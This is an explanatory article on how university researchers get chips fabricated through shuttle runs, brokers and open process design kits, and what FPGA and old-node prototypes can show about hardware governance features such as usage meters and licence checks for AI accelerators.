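# Academic access to chip fabrication, and what FPGA and old-node prototypes show about governance features in AI accelerators

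## What is a tapeout, and why does hardware for verifying AI agreements raise the question?

A tapeout is the moment when designers send a finished chip layout to a factory. Engineers also use the word for the whole effort of producing a chip. The term dates from the years when the files travelled on magnetic tape. Before tapeout, correcting a mistake in the files takes engineers some time. Afterwards, the factory makes plates from the files and uses them to print the chips, so a correction requires new plates and a wait for new chips.

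Tapeouts matter to AI policy because several proposals for verifying AI agreements depend on circuits in or near AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, such as data-centre GPUs. Two states that agreed to limit their training runs would each want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to open its data centres and models to the other's inspectors. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for putting the check in hardware because anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects and a few companies dominate their supply. A governance feature is a hardware function that lets an outside party verify or limit the use of an accelerator.

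A hardware feature for verifying AI agreements has to be built before anyone can show that it works. University researchers can rarely afford fabrication on the processes that accelerator makers use, so they work with simulators, reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) and older manufacturing processes. How much their results prove depends on how far the work got toward a finished chip.

### From specification to working chip

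Suppose a university group wants to build a usage meter, a circuit that counts how much work an accelerator does and reports the total. The group first specifies what the meter counts, how often it reports, and what happens when usage reaches the limit. Later checks compare the circuit with this specification, so they can miss gaps in it. If the specification covers only operations in the matrix units and the chip's owner moves work to the vector units, the meter will undercount despite passing all its tests.

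Next the engineers write the register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes the circuit's behaviour cycle by cycle. They run it in a simulator, a program that lets them inspect every signal at every step. This should catch plain logic errors, but simulation is slow. A 32-bit counter that advances once per cycle returns to zero after about 4.3 billion cycles, or 1.8 seconds at the 2,400 MHz peak clock that AMD lists for its Instinct MI455X accelerator. A simulator running a thousand cycles per second would need seven weeks to reach that point. An engineer who thinks of the overflow can start the counter near its limit and see the fault at once, but this shortcut doesn't help with faults that nobody thought of.

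A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a finished chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure to behave like another digital circuit. An FPGA loaded with the meter's RTL and clocked at 100 MHz reaches the overflow in 43 seconds. It can also run with real drivers and real network traffic, where the group may find that software sometimes reads the count halfway through an update. The group can change the design by recompiling it, without buying new plates. But the FPGA has its own wiring and a slower clock, so it shows little about how large or fast the meter would be inside an accelerator.

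Those figures begin to appear when the group turns the RTL into a layout. Software translates the code into logic gates, places them and routes the wires between them. It needs the factory's process design kit (PDK), the files that describe what the factory's process can make and that designers use to draw and check circuits. Most PDKs require a non-disclosure agreement, though open ones do not. Before tapeout, the engineers run final checks that the layout obeys the factory's spacing rules, that it matches the intended circuit and that every signal arrives in time. At 2,400 MHz a cycle lasts 0.42 nanoseconds, and a counter with correct logic can still fail if a carry cannot pass through all its digits in that time.

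After tapeout, the factory makes a mask set, the patterned plates that it uses to print the chip's layers. For each layer, it coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive material, exposes it through a mask, then etches the pattern or deposits new material. It then cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies, and a packaging plant mounts them and adds their external connections. Automatic equipment checks for manufacturing defects, and then the designers power up the chip and run software on it, a stage called bring-up. Engineers can measure the real power draw, heat and electrical noise only once they have the physical chip. Faults are also harder to diagnose than before tapeout, because engineers see only what the pins and built-in test circuits expose.

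A design fault appears in every chip on the wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reports that masks for an advanced process often cost tens of millions of dollars, and that a re-spin, meaning a new round of tapeout and manufacture, adds months of delay and tens of millions more. Even without a re-spin, a complex chip typically takes 9 to 12 months to go from first silicon to production. University groups reduce the cost by sharing one mask set among many designs, but they still have to wait for the next run.

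Re-spins are normal in industry. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents from chip projects reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if the problem looks hard. The sample also leans towards demanding designs. The summary of findings in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) lists 320 participants from chip projects and 284 from FPGA projects, with processors, GPUs and AI accelerators strongly represented. A small meter on an old process is an easier job. The reported causes of re-spins are more useful here. Logic and functional errors remain a major contributor, and respondents also reported problems with firmware, security, power, clocking and timing. An FPGA prototype can expose the logic errors and some of the firmware errors, but it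 cannot test the final chip's power and timing.

### What a process node is, and which ones accelerators use

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a length such as 130 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. According to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, through the 1970s and 1980s this length matched both the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which halved the area each transistor took up and so doubled the number that fit. In the mid-1990s these lengths stopped matching. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, and Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates.

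To measure real dimensions, engineers use the smallest distance between neighbouring gates and the smallest distance between neighbouring wires. The product of the two is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. For the 5 nm generation, Moore gives 48 nm between gates and 36 nm between wires, or about 1,700 square nanometres. A square 5 nm on a side would cover only 25. Buyers can still tell from the name which generation is on offer, and a newer generation generally has denser transistors, uses less energy per operation and needs more expensive masks.

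From here on, "old node" means a process at 22 nm or above, which includes the 130 and 180 nm processes that the open design kits cover. "Advanced node" means a process at 16 nm or below, and "leading edge" means the newest of these, roughly 5 nm and below.

Current accelerators are made on the most advanced manufacturing processes. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and lists it as having 320 billion transistors, made on 2 nm and 3 nm processes by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the largest contract chipmaker. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU uses TSMC's 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. NVIDIA says it has 336 billion transistors on two joined dies, each as large as the printing equipment allows. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*, published on an enthusiast site, includes a roadmap table that puts the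 preceding generation, Blackwell, on TSMC's 4NP process, Hopper on 5 nm and Ampere on 7 nm, and goes back to a 16 nm part from 2016. According to that table, NVIDIA has not sold a data-centre GPU made on an old node for a decade.

An accelerator is also now made of several pieces of silicon. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes four compute dies stacked on each of two larger dies, which connect to twelve stacks of memory and two input/output dies. AMD can therefore combine dies made with different manufacturing processes in one product, and a governance circuit does not have to be on the same die as the fastest logic.

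### Where the governance circuits would sit

Proposals differ in what they want to check, but for anyone planning a prototype the more important difference is where the circuit goes.

On-chip metering and licensing puts the verification hardware on the accelerator itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module blocks the chip unless its firmware is valid and, where the rules require one, it holds a current operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. O'Gara and colleagues list the parts that such mechanisms use, among them secure meters, real-time clocks and counters that can only go up. The smallest version, an off-switch block, stops one essential function unless it has recently received a valid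 signed licence. Any of these circuits has to connect to something the accelerator cannot run without, or the owner could leave the circuit idle.

A guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that sits alongside an AI accelerator. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) place it between the accelerator and everything outside, where it can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. One enclosure holds the processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys the device uses to sign its reports, and it could also blow fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

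The keys let many devices combine their reports. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One MI455X, running at its peak 8-bit rate of 20.1 quadrillion operations per second, would take about 158 years to reach that threshold, so no single device's meter could register such a run. Petrie and colleagues propose that the processors authenticate one another's messages, add up their counts and sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the exact figure.

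Attestation and location checks need less new silicon. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself and the software it is running, and a remote party checks the signature. CNAS points out that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and NVIDIA includes related functions in Rubin under the name confidential computing. The signing key and a little cryptographic logic sit on the accelerator. A location check adds servers at known places. In one version, a server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after two milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 300 km away. Network delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never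 nearer. An attacker who copied the key into another device close to the server would defeat the check.

Monitors attached from outside require no changes to the accelerator. A network tap copies the traffic on a data-centre link and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that the owner cannot later produce a different record. A power meter on a rack would show roughly when the chips are busy. Because these devices are separate from the accelerator, their makers can use any chip process that is fast enough, though speed is a real constraint when Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 3,600 gigabytes per second. Outside monitoring can also conflict with on-chip features. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, partly to verify which chips are working together, but a tap on an encrypted link records only ciphertext unless the owner hands over the keys.

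### Three claims that a prototype can support

When a research group reports building a working meter or licence check, the report may support any of three claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

The logic claim is that the circuit meets its specification. Simulation and FPGA tests give direct evidence about this. The RTL is largely the same whichever factory makes the chip, so a logic error found on an FPGA would usually also be present in a 3 nm chip.

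The overhead claim is that the accelerator's maker can accept the circuit's effect on speed and area. Evidence for this first becomes available at the layout stage, and it is weaker the more the design kit differs from the target process. Area alone is seldom the obstacle for a small block. A licence checker with a million transistors would equal about 0.0003 percent of Rubin's transistor count. The speed a block needs depends on where it sits on the chip. A block that checks a licence once an hour can be slow, but a guarantee processor that inspects everything entering and leaving the chip has to keep up with all its links.

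Correct logic is not enough to establish the security claim, which is that the feature withstands an attacker who has the hardware in hand. Suppose the meter saves its count to a separate memory chip whenever the power goes off. The owner could copy the memory's contents on Monday, train a model all week, write the old contents back on Friday and restart the machine. The meter would then continue from Monday's count, exactly as its RTL prescribes. An attacker can also open the package, disturb the supply voltage to force errors, or read secrets from a side channel, an unintended physical signal such as power draw. Researchers can test such attacks only on a physical object, and the results may depend on its manufacturing process, package and enclosure.

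The security a chip needs depends on who holds it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and notes that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Where inspectors can visit occasionally, CNAS thinks tamper evidence, which reveals interference without necessarily preventing it, may be enough. Tamper resistance, which prevents interference, becomes necessary as visits become rarer. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to reach adequate hardware security, and named tamper evidence and tamper-proofing as the main difficulty.

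## How do universities get chips made on shared runs?

Attack tests need physical chips, but a research group needs only a few dozen of them. A factory's costs barely fall for such a small order, because the mask set costs the same for fifty chips as for fifty thousand. A multi-project wafer (MPW) run, or shuttle, prints many groups' designs from one mask set, so each group pays only for the area it uses. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute pioneered these runs in 1981 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By mid-1985 its service, MOSIS, had fabricated more than 1,700 designs in a single year (James, 2026, *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*).

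Most universities still go through a broker. A large factory has little reason to deal with a customer who wants forty chips, so the broker buys space on a run, resells it in small pieces and handles the agreements and file checks. The main European broker is Europractice, a consortium of five research organisations. Its customers submitted 753 designs to 14 factories in 2025, according to Europractice's *Activity Report* (2026).

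### How a shuttle run works

Europractice sells space on a 28 nm TSMC run that tapes out on 10 November 2026. According to its *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2025), groups had to reserve their area by 3 August and sign a quotation or purchase order by 11 September. They must submit a trial layout by 14 October and the final one by 8 November. TSMC should ship the chips around 31 January 2027, about six months after the reservation deadline.

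Europractice wants the final files two weeks earlier from groups that use ready-made circuit blocks from outside suppliers, because TSMC has to merge those blocks into the layout. Europractice also warns that TSMC asks for a new submission even for a minor typo or a missing file.

After the last deadline, the factory arranges the designs side by side within the field, the rectangle that the printing machine exposes in one shot. The machine repeats the field across the wafer, so every field contains one copy of every design. The largest standard field measures 26 by 33 mm, and about 60 whole fields of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. Muse Semiconductor, a US broker for TSMC processes, supplies 100 dies per design from 300 mm wafers, so two wafers are enough. It supplies 40 from the 200 mm wafers that factories use for some older processes. Europractice typically delivers 20 to 50 dies per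 design.

The dies normally arrive unpackaged and untested. Europractice checks each layout against the factory's drawing and electrical rules and takes dies only from wafers that the factory has qualified. Neither step would reveal a usage meter that counts the wrong thing. The university group would discover that error when it first tests the chips, and would then need another run to fix it.

How soon a group can try again depends on the run schedule. Europractice's *X-FAB Run Schedule 2026* (2025) lists two small-design runs a year on one 180 nm process at X-FAB, a German contract chipmaker. Chips from the 20 April run ship on 28 September, but groups must reserve space on the October run by 7 September and submit a trial layout by the day the chips ship. A group that finds a fault in its April chips will probably have to wait for a run in 2027. On TSMC's 65 nm process, chips from the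 regular 10 March run ship around 22 May, three days before reservations close for the September run, and the final layout is due on 13 September. A group could therefore make two attempts within a year.

The age of a process doesn't reliably predict the time from tapeout to shipment. TSMC takes about two months at 130 nm and a little under three at 28 and 22 nm. X-FAB's two 180 nm processes take between five and seven months.

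### What a shared run costs

A simple formula describes how the participants split the bill:

price ≈ (*a*/*A*) × (*M* + *W*) + *P*

Here *a* is the area of one group's design, *A* the area of the field, *M* the cost of the mask set, *W* the cost of the wafers and *P* the cost of packaging that group's chips.

In its 2026 price list, Europractice charges eligible academics €15,920 for a 5 by 5 mm block on the 180 nm process of UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. If the field measures 20 by 20 mm, the size Europractice uses elsewhere as an example, it holds sixteen blocks, and *a*/*A* is 25/400, or 6.25 percent. If all sixteen sell at the academic price, the run brings in about €255,000, which has to cover the masks, the wafers and everyone's margin. A group that ordered the run alone would pay roughly that sum. The 6.25 percent share agrees with Europractice's statement that sharing can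 cut the cost of a prototype to between 5 and 10 percent of a dedicated run.

The formula assumes that customers take all sixteen blocks. If they took only ten, the price per block would have to be about €25,500 to cover the same costs. Brokers publish prices in advance, so they or the factory absorb the shortfall. Low demand can also delay a run. UMS, a European maker of specialised radio chips, tells customers that it may postpone a run if they have booked less than 10 mm² in total. Runs on mainstream processes are sometimes cut too. In its schedule for small TSMC designs, Europractice (2025) cancelled a 65 nm run and reduced 130 nm to a single run for 2026, without giving reasons.

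Minimum areas also make small designs cost more than their proportional share of a run. Many research circuits are much smaller than a factory's standard block, so Europractice buys some blocks and resells them in pieces, a scheme it calls mini@sic. It divides UMC's block into nine squares of about 2.3 mm² and sells each for €3,430. All nine cost €30,870, almost twice the price of the undivided block, but a group with a tiny design still pays far less than it would for a whole block.

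The table gives the academic price of a 2 mm² chip, calculated from Europractice's 2026 price list. Where the smallest order is larger than 2 mm², the table gives the price of that order.

| Process | Smallest order | Price | Runs listed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMC 180 nm | 2.3 mm² | €3,430 | 2 |
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm (open kit) | 6 mm² | €4,980 | 2 |
| X-FAB 180 nm | 2.3 mm² | €5,300 | 2 |
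| TSMC 65 nm | 1 mm² | €7,291 | 5 |
| TSMC 40 nm | 3 mm² | €18,386 | 2 |
| TSMC 28 nm | 1 mm² | €16,849 | 5 |
| GlobalFoundries 22 nm | 1 mm² | €43,600 | 8 |

At 65 nm, 2 mm² holds a few million transistors, enough for a licence checker that uses one million. Fabricating one therefore costs about as much as a good laboratory instrument. The 40 nm chip costs more than the 28 nm one because Europractice's minimum area at 40 nm is 3 mm².

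At 28 nm, the formula gives much less than the actual price. The mask set for Stanford's 28 nm shuttle, described below, costs more than $1.1 million. On a 26 by 33 mm field, a 2 mm² design's share is about $2,600, less than a sixth of what Europractice charges. The rest covers wafers, unsold space, checking, support and any margin the factory adds, but the published prices don't list these separately.

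Academic customers have to qualify for the prices in the table. According to Europractice's *2025 Run Schedules and Prices*, the customer must be an academic or research institution in the EU or one of seventeen other countries, including the UK, Switzerland, Israel and Turkey. It must have paid for full membership, and the chip must be for education or publicly funded research. Other customers pay the standard price, which comes to about €19,800 for the 28 nm chip.

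### Which brokers are there, and what do they require?

Europractice accepts designs from universities anywhere in the world and offers nearly 90 technologies, including photonics and sensors as well as ordinary digital processes. It describes several of its TSMC shuttles as "extremely loaded" and keeps waiting lists for runs that fill up.

CMP, the Grenoble broker that many older chip papers acknowledge, is now part of the Europractice network. Europractice's *About Us* lists it as CIME-P, the partner responsible for Circuits Multi-Projects. When the Grenoble centre began its current service in late 2022, it planned two or three runs a year with up to thirty customers on a wafer, according to MINATEC's *Multi-project circuit prototyping at CIME Nanotech* (2022). It holds design kits from STMicroelectronics, the Franco-Italian chipmaker. Projects don't compete for selection and only have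 to pass a simple technical check.

In the United States, the University of Southern California relaunched its service as MOSIS 2.0 in 2023 and opened it to outside customers in 2024. MOSIS 2.0's *Offered MPW Services* lists TSMC processes from 12 to 130 nm, with two to ten runs a year, and Samsung processes at 28, 65 and 130 nm, with two to four. James reports that a July 2026 agreement with GlobalFoundries lets customers start on a shared run and move to full production at the same factory.

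Muse Semiconductor, founded in 2018 mainly to serve university researchers, handles only TSMC processes. It combines several small projects into one block, so customers can order as little as 1 mm² on popular processes. They can cancel without charge until the final layout deadline, seven days before tapeout. GS Microelectronics, a chip design and manufacturing company, bought Muse in October 2025 and intends to keep offering the shared runs, according to Evertiq's *GSME acquires Muse Semiconductor* (2025).

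Canadian academics can get chips made through CMC Microsystems, which sells subscriptions to universities. CMC's *ST 28 nm FD-SOI CMOS* gives a list price of $14,030 per mm² with a minimum of 1.25 mm², so the smallest order costs about $17,500 and yields around 30 chips. Academic subscribers pay less. STMicroelectronics prohibits medical and military uses of this process. A group building hardware to verify an agreement between states would do well to ask STMicroelectronics whether it considers the project military before starting the layout.

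Commercial factories also ask for confidentiality. Muse requires a mutual non-disclosure agreement, then a three-way agreement with TSMC and the customer that allows Muse to pass on the PDK and the design rule manual. A customer who wants TSMC's standard cells (ready-made logic gates that software assembles into a layout) or its memory blocks signs a third agreement. Muse says TSMC usually supplies the cells and memory blocks at no cost.

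Under such agreements, a university can normally publish its own RTL and measurements but not the layout, which contains the factory's cells and reveals its design rules. This is a particular problem for verification hardware. An inspector from another state who wanted to compare a finished guarantee processor with its layout, to rule out a hidden circuit, would need TSMC's permission as well as the designers'. The open PDKs at 130 and 180 nm remove this obstacle.

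### Two timetables for 2026

SkyWater, a US contract chipmaker, takes designs directly as well as through MOSIS. A customer contacts the company, discusses the project with one of its engineers and downloads a PDK. For each run, SkyWater's 2026 calendar lists the date when submissions are due and, two weeks later, the date when the company stops accepting them. It lists only two runs for the 130 nm process, which also has an open PDK, with windows of 1 to 15 January and 1 to 15 April.

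A group that finished a 130 nm design in May therefore had to wait for the next year's calendar or switch to one of SkyWater's two 90 nm processes. One is a low-noise process for sensors, with windows in August and November. The other, which SkyWater developed for chips that must withstand radiation, had a window in June and has one more from 29 November to 13 December. Switching would mean generating and checking the layout again with a different PDK. The calendar gives no shipping dates, so a group planning a thesis around the chip would have to ask SkyWater.

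The California-Pacific-Northwest AI Hardware Hub, which Stanford leads, is organising a private 28 nm shuttle run at TSMC and selecting projects by competition. According to Wong and Omid-Zohoor's *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle* (2026), applications opened on 25 March 2026, and selection was scheduled to start on 15 April. The organisers aim to choose 20 to 25 projects and to tape out on 10 November. An earlier pilot run at 40 nm taped out in January 2026, with finished wafers expected in May. If the 28 nm run takes as long, its wafers will be ready around March 2027, about a year after applications opened.

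The hub pays for the whole $1.1 million mask set, which works out to $44,000 to $55,000 per project when 20 to 25 projects share it. Participants pay for the wafers they order and for any further processing, packaging and support. Each design gets a block of roughly 1 by 1 mm to 4 by 4 mm.

The shuttle is for what its organisers call CMOS+X, standard silicon circuits with a new material or device added on top. Every project must include and pay for such an addition, so an ordinary licence checker would not qualify. A usage meter could qualify if it stored its count in an experimental memory built above the circuit, which would also make it harder for the owner to restore an old count. Participants receive intact wafers for making these additions, whereas Muse removes other customers' projects before it ships a wafer, leaving it usable only for electrical probing.

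The eligibility rules would hinder research on international verification. Participants must be US entities, join the hub and sign a four-way non-disclosure agreement with the hub, the wafer broker and TSMC. All the silicon must stay in the United States. A Stanford group could not send its chips to a laboratory in Beijing or Geneva for people there to try to break, though a foreign government would have good reason to want to test the device itself before trusting it.

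### What the shuttle price leaves out

A group needs design software before it can start drawing a chip, and this software ordinarily costs a company far more than a small shuttle block. Europractice negotiates academic prices with the vendors. Its members make a one-off payment for each licence bundle and then pay an annual charge, according to Europractice's *How to Order Details*. New members must pay at least one invoice before they receive any licences. Europractice's public price list shows annual charges of €220 per site for Intel's FPGA software and €580 for a five-licence bundle of layout-automation tools. These are minor items in a full design flow, and only members can see the main Siemens price list.

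Academic licences also limit the design tools to teaching and non-commercial research. If an accelerator company wanted to adopt a university's governance block, the university would need an agreement with the tool vendors. Europractice has a procedure for this, and it lets spin-outs design a proof-of-concept chip with low-cost licences and pay a further fee when they commercialise it.

Staff time usually costs more than the silicon. The schedule for the 40 nm pilot in NW-AI Hub's *Upcoming CXR MPW Shuttle* allowed two months to recruit participants, five months for design and for assembling the run, and three months for fabrication and the processing that follows. If two researchers worked on a chip throughout those five months and each cost the university €5,000 a month, their time would cost €50,000, nearly seven times the €7,291 that Europractice charges for 2 mm² at 65 nm. Testing adds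 to the cost, because the chips need packages, a circuit board and test software, and bring-up can take months if the chip doesn't work as designed.

A cheaper process therefore saves less than one might expect from its price. Moving the same design from 65 nm to UMC's 180 nm process would save about €3,900 on fabrication, less than one month's pay for one of the researchers. The move might also give the group fewer chances to correct a mistake, since Europractice lists two small-design runs a year on UMC's process and five on TSMC's.

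### What became of the public schemes?

Public money has supported shuttles from the beginning. According to MOSIS 2.0, DARPA paid for the first MOSIS runs, then in 1985 joined the US National Science Foundation in a programme that gave universities that taught chip design access to fabrication. The present service belongs to one of eight regional hubs in the Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department programme that also includes the Stanford-led hub. James reports that MOSIS 2.0 aims to reach $20 million in annual revenue and support itself within a few years. If it succeeds, researchers may have to cover more of the cost from their own grants.

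The United States had planned a larger scheme, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Natcast, a non-profit created to run the centre, was to give researchers and start-ups shared access to design tools and prototyping. In August 2025 the Commerce Department declared the arrangement unlawful and said it would take back the $7.4 billion the Biden administration had committed to Natcast. The Stanford shuttle can still pay for a mask set because its money comes through the Defense Department's programme, but that funding covers a narrower set of projects.

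European funding has been steadier. Europractice (2026) announced in February that it had secured EU funding until September 2028. The subsidy mainly pays for services such as price negotiation, training and technical support, and each group still buys its own chip area. ClassIC, a planned scheme for undergraduates, will put several students' circuits on one die to cut the cost further.

The EU Chips Design Platform (EuroCDP) mainly serves start-ups and small firms, while Europractice serves only universities and their youngest spin-outs. In May 2026 Siemens became the first software vendor to sign a framework agreement with the platform's public funder, according to DailyCADCAM's *Siemens Streamlines EDA Software Access for European Electronics Industry* (2026). Companies selected for the platform can license Siemens' design software at prices fixed in advance. A university group that wanted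 to turn a tested governance block into a product would probably move from Europractice to EuroCDP, and would then need commercial licences for its design tools.

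## What did open design kits make possible, and what happened when Efabless closed?

An open process design kit (PDK) requires no confidentiality agreement, so designers can publish every layer of a chip they draw with it. In 2020, Google and SkyWater released SKY130, the first open kit for a commercial factory's process. It covers SkyWater's 130 nm process. For the next few years, the main way to get a cheap chip made with that kit was through a start-up called Efabless, which closed without warning around 1 March 2025.

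### What does an open kit contain?

IHP, a German research institute with its own pilot factory, publishes a kit for one of its 130 nm processes. In *Open-source process design kit based on IHP-SG13G2 technology*, Herman (2025) describes what he and his colleagues put in it. Device models let a simulator predict the current through a transistor at given voltages, for a typical wafer and for the best and worst cases. One set of checks tests whether the factory can print a layout. Another works out the circuit from the finished layout and compares it with the one the designer intended. For digital work, the kit has 84 standard cells, input/output cells that connect a chip to its pins, and memory blocks in several sizes. Each cell comes with a description of its logic, timing and outline, and a full drawing of its layers.

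Tampere University's *SkyWater Open Source PDK* lists free, open programs that cover every step from RTL to a finished SKY130 layout, and gives the download size as about 7 gigabytes. A group can therefore reach tapeout without the software licences that Europractice negotiates.

Suppose a university publishes a usage meter made with a TSMC kit. It can release the RTL and report that the meter takes up 0.02 mm² and runs at 400 MHz, but readers must sign an agreement with TSMC before they can check those figures. If the university used SKY130, it could also release the layout, the scripts and the version of the kit. Readers could then rerun the software, measure the area and look for a slow path that the university missed. IHP requires this kind of record. Designers who submitted to its March 2026 run had to state a licence, link to a repository and name the exact version of the kit, according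 to *Open-Silicon MPW March 2026 Documentation* (Herman, 2026).

Students can also learn from other people's layouts. The service wafer.space, described below, taped out its first run in late 2025, and 29 of the designs are public. According to wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3*, they range from simple test structures to a processor that can run Linux. One slot went to a Japanese community project in which 14 beginners each drew an analogue circuit.

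A group working on governance features could start from security circuits that others have already tested. In *Tiny Tapeout*, Ansell (2025) mentions a test chip by Zedulo that reuses two blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust (the small circuit a chip relies on to check its own firmware). Zedulo adapted the blocks to GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. The blocks only connect two kinds of serial link, so the chip is evidence that OpenTitan's code can move between factories but doesn't test its cryptography.

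Open kits still have gaps. In August 2025 Herman listed noise simulation and the extraction of parasitics (the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires) as unfinished work for IHP's analogue designers. A simulation that leaves out wire capacitance will predict a faster chip than the factory delivers. Herman also warns that the open rule check is only a pre-check, so a layout that passes it could still fail at the factory.

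### SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and IHP compared

Three open kits lead to real chips.

| | SKY130 | GF180MCU | SG13G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | SkyWater, United States | GlobalFoundries, Singapore | IHP, Germany |
| Node | 130 nm | 180 nm | 130 nm |
| Metal layers | 5, plus one for local wiring | 5 | 7 |
| Notable devices | High-voltage transistors | Capacitors and high-value resistors | Very fast bipolar transistors for radio |
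| Memory | Non-volatile cells (SONOS) | SRAM blocks | SRAM blocks in fixed sizes |
| Routes in 2026 | SkyWater, ChipFoundry, Cadence | wafer.space, Europractice | IHP's open runs |

The memory row matters most for a usage meter. A meter built only with SRAM would lose its count when the power goes off, so it would need a separate memory chip, which lets an owner restore an old count. SkyWater's process includes SONOS cells, which hold trapped electric charge without power. SkyWater counts them among the features that other factories normally charge extra for. A meter could keep its count in these cells on its own die, and an owner would have to attack the chip itself to change it. IHP (2025) has one-time-programmable memory on its roadmap. A circuit can set each bit once and never clear it, which suits a counter that must only go up.

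GlobalFoundries' process is the oldest of the three and the least dense. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* expects it to reach about half the density of SKY130, so the same licence checker would need roughly twice the area. IHP's process is unusual for its bipolar transistors, which work at up to 350 GHz. A licence checker doesn't need them, and IHP offers a cheaper version without them, SG13CMOS.

IHP's newest open kit is for joining several different dies in one package. Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* (2026) describes it as the first European open kit of this kind that also has a route to fabrication. Accelerators already combine dies in this way, so university groups can use the kit to practise it. Progress towards newer nodes has been slower. Tampere University notes that in 2022 the US Defense Department approved $27 million for open-source design on SkyWater's 90 nm process,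 but the services that replaced Efabless all offer 130 or 180 nm.

### Kits for processes that don't exist

A researcher who wants to lay out a circuit at 7 nm without a confidentiality agreement can use a predictive kit. Arizona State University and Arm published the best-known one, ASAP7, in 2016. They chose plausible dimensions, drawing rules and transistor behaviour for a 7 nm process and put them in the format of a real kit. A designer can use ASAP7 to turn RTL into a layout and estimate its area, delay and power. But no factory makes chips to those rules, so nobody can tape out the layout.

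Comparisons made with a predictive kit are more reliable than its absolute figures. A group might lay out a matrix unit with and without a usage meter and find that the meter adds 0.4 percent to the area. That percentage would be the same even if every cell in ASAP7 were 20 percent larger than the equivalent TSMC cell. The group would be less confident about the meter's effect on clock speed. If the meter needs one long wire across the matrix unit and ASAP7 understates the resistance of long wires, the meter could slow a real accelerator even though it didn't slow the predicted one.

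A predictive kit can therefore provide some evidence for the overhead claim but almost none for the security claim, because a simulated power draw is only as accurate as its assumptions about the transistors.

### How Efabless made small runs cheap

Efabless bought manufacturing runs from SkyWater and divided them among designers who could not have dealt with the factory themselves. Google paid for the first runs, which were free to designers who published their work. SkyWater reports that the first run was open for 30 days and filled all 40 slots. About 60 percent of the designs came from software, FPGA and hardware developers who weren't chip specialists. The designs included five RISC-V processors, a cryptocurrency miner and a radio for amateur satellites.

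Newcomers could take part because Efabless had already designed much of the chip. Its Caravel frame contained a small processor and circuits for starting up and testing a design, and designers placed their own circuits in the empty space inside. Each project owner received four development boards along with the chips.

In 2021 Efabless added a paid service, chipIgnite, for people who wanted a guaranteed place or didn't want to publish. According to Efabless, $9,750 bought 10 mm² of space, five evaluation boards, and either 100 chips in ordinary packages or 300 in smaller ones. That comes to $97.50 or $32.50 per chip. Efabless planned the first run around university courses, including one at Stanford, with designs due on 18 June and chips in early October.

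Tiny Tapeout, a separate company run by Matt Venn, divided the space further by putting many small designs on one chip as tiles, with a selector circuit that connects one design at a time to the pins. Every customer received the same chip and switched it to their own design. Halfacree, in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, reports prices as low as $100 per design.

On GlobalFoundries' process, Tiny Tapeout aims for about 1,000 standard cells per tile, which is enough for a simple usage counter. If an average cell has eight transistors, a licence checker with a million transistors would fill 125 tiles. Tiny Tapeout charged €50 per tile for a run in September 2025, so the checker would have cost €6,250, about the price of 2 mm² at 65 nm from Europractice, and taken up more than a third of the run's 300 or so tiles.

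### The shutdown and the stranded chips

In early 2025 Efabless's Michael Wishart promised "a bright future" and said that 50 academic institutions used the company and that it had taped out 80 commercial designs. Less than a month later, Halfacree reports, the company announced on its website that it had stopped operating "due to funding challenges". Halfacree also cites sources who suggested that a grant the company was counting on never arrived, but this remains unconfirmed. Tiny Tapeout (2025) gives a slightly different account, saying that a funding round everyone expected to close fell through, and adds that it knows nothing beyond what is public.

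Efabless's closure interrupted three Tiny Tapeout runs at different stages. Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear* (2025) lists 135 projects on the eighth run, TT08, and nearly 370 on the ninth, TT09. The TT08 chips had been made but not packaged. The TT09 wafers were still in SkyWater's factory, and TT10 had not reached it. Tiny Tapeout said in *Efabless shuts down* that it didn't know whether it would ever receive the TT08 and TT09 chips, and offered refunds if it couldn't ship them.

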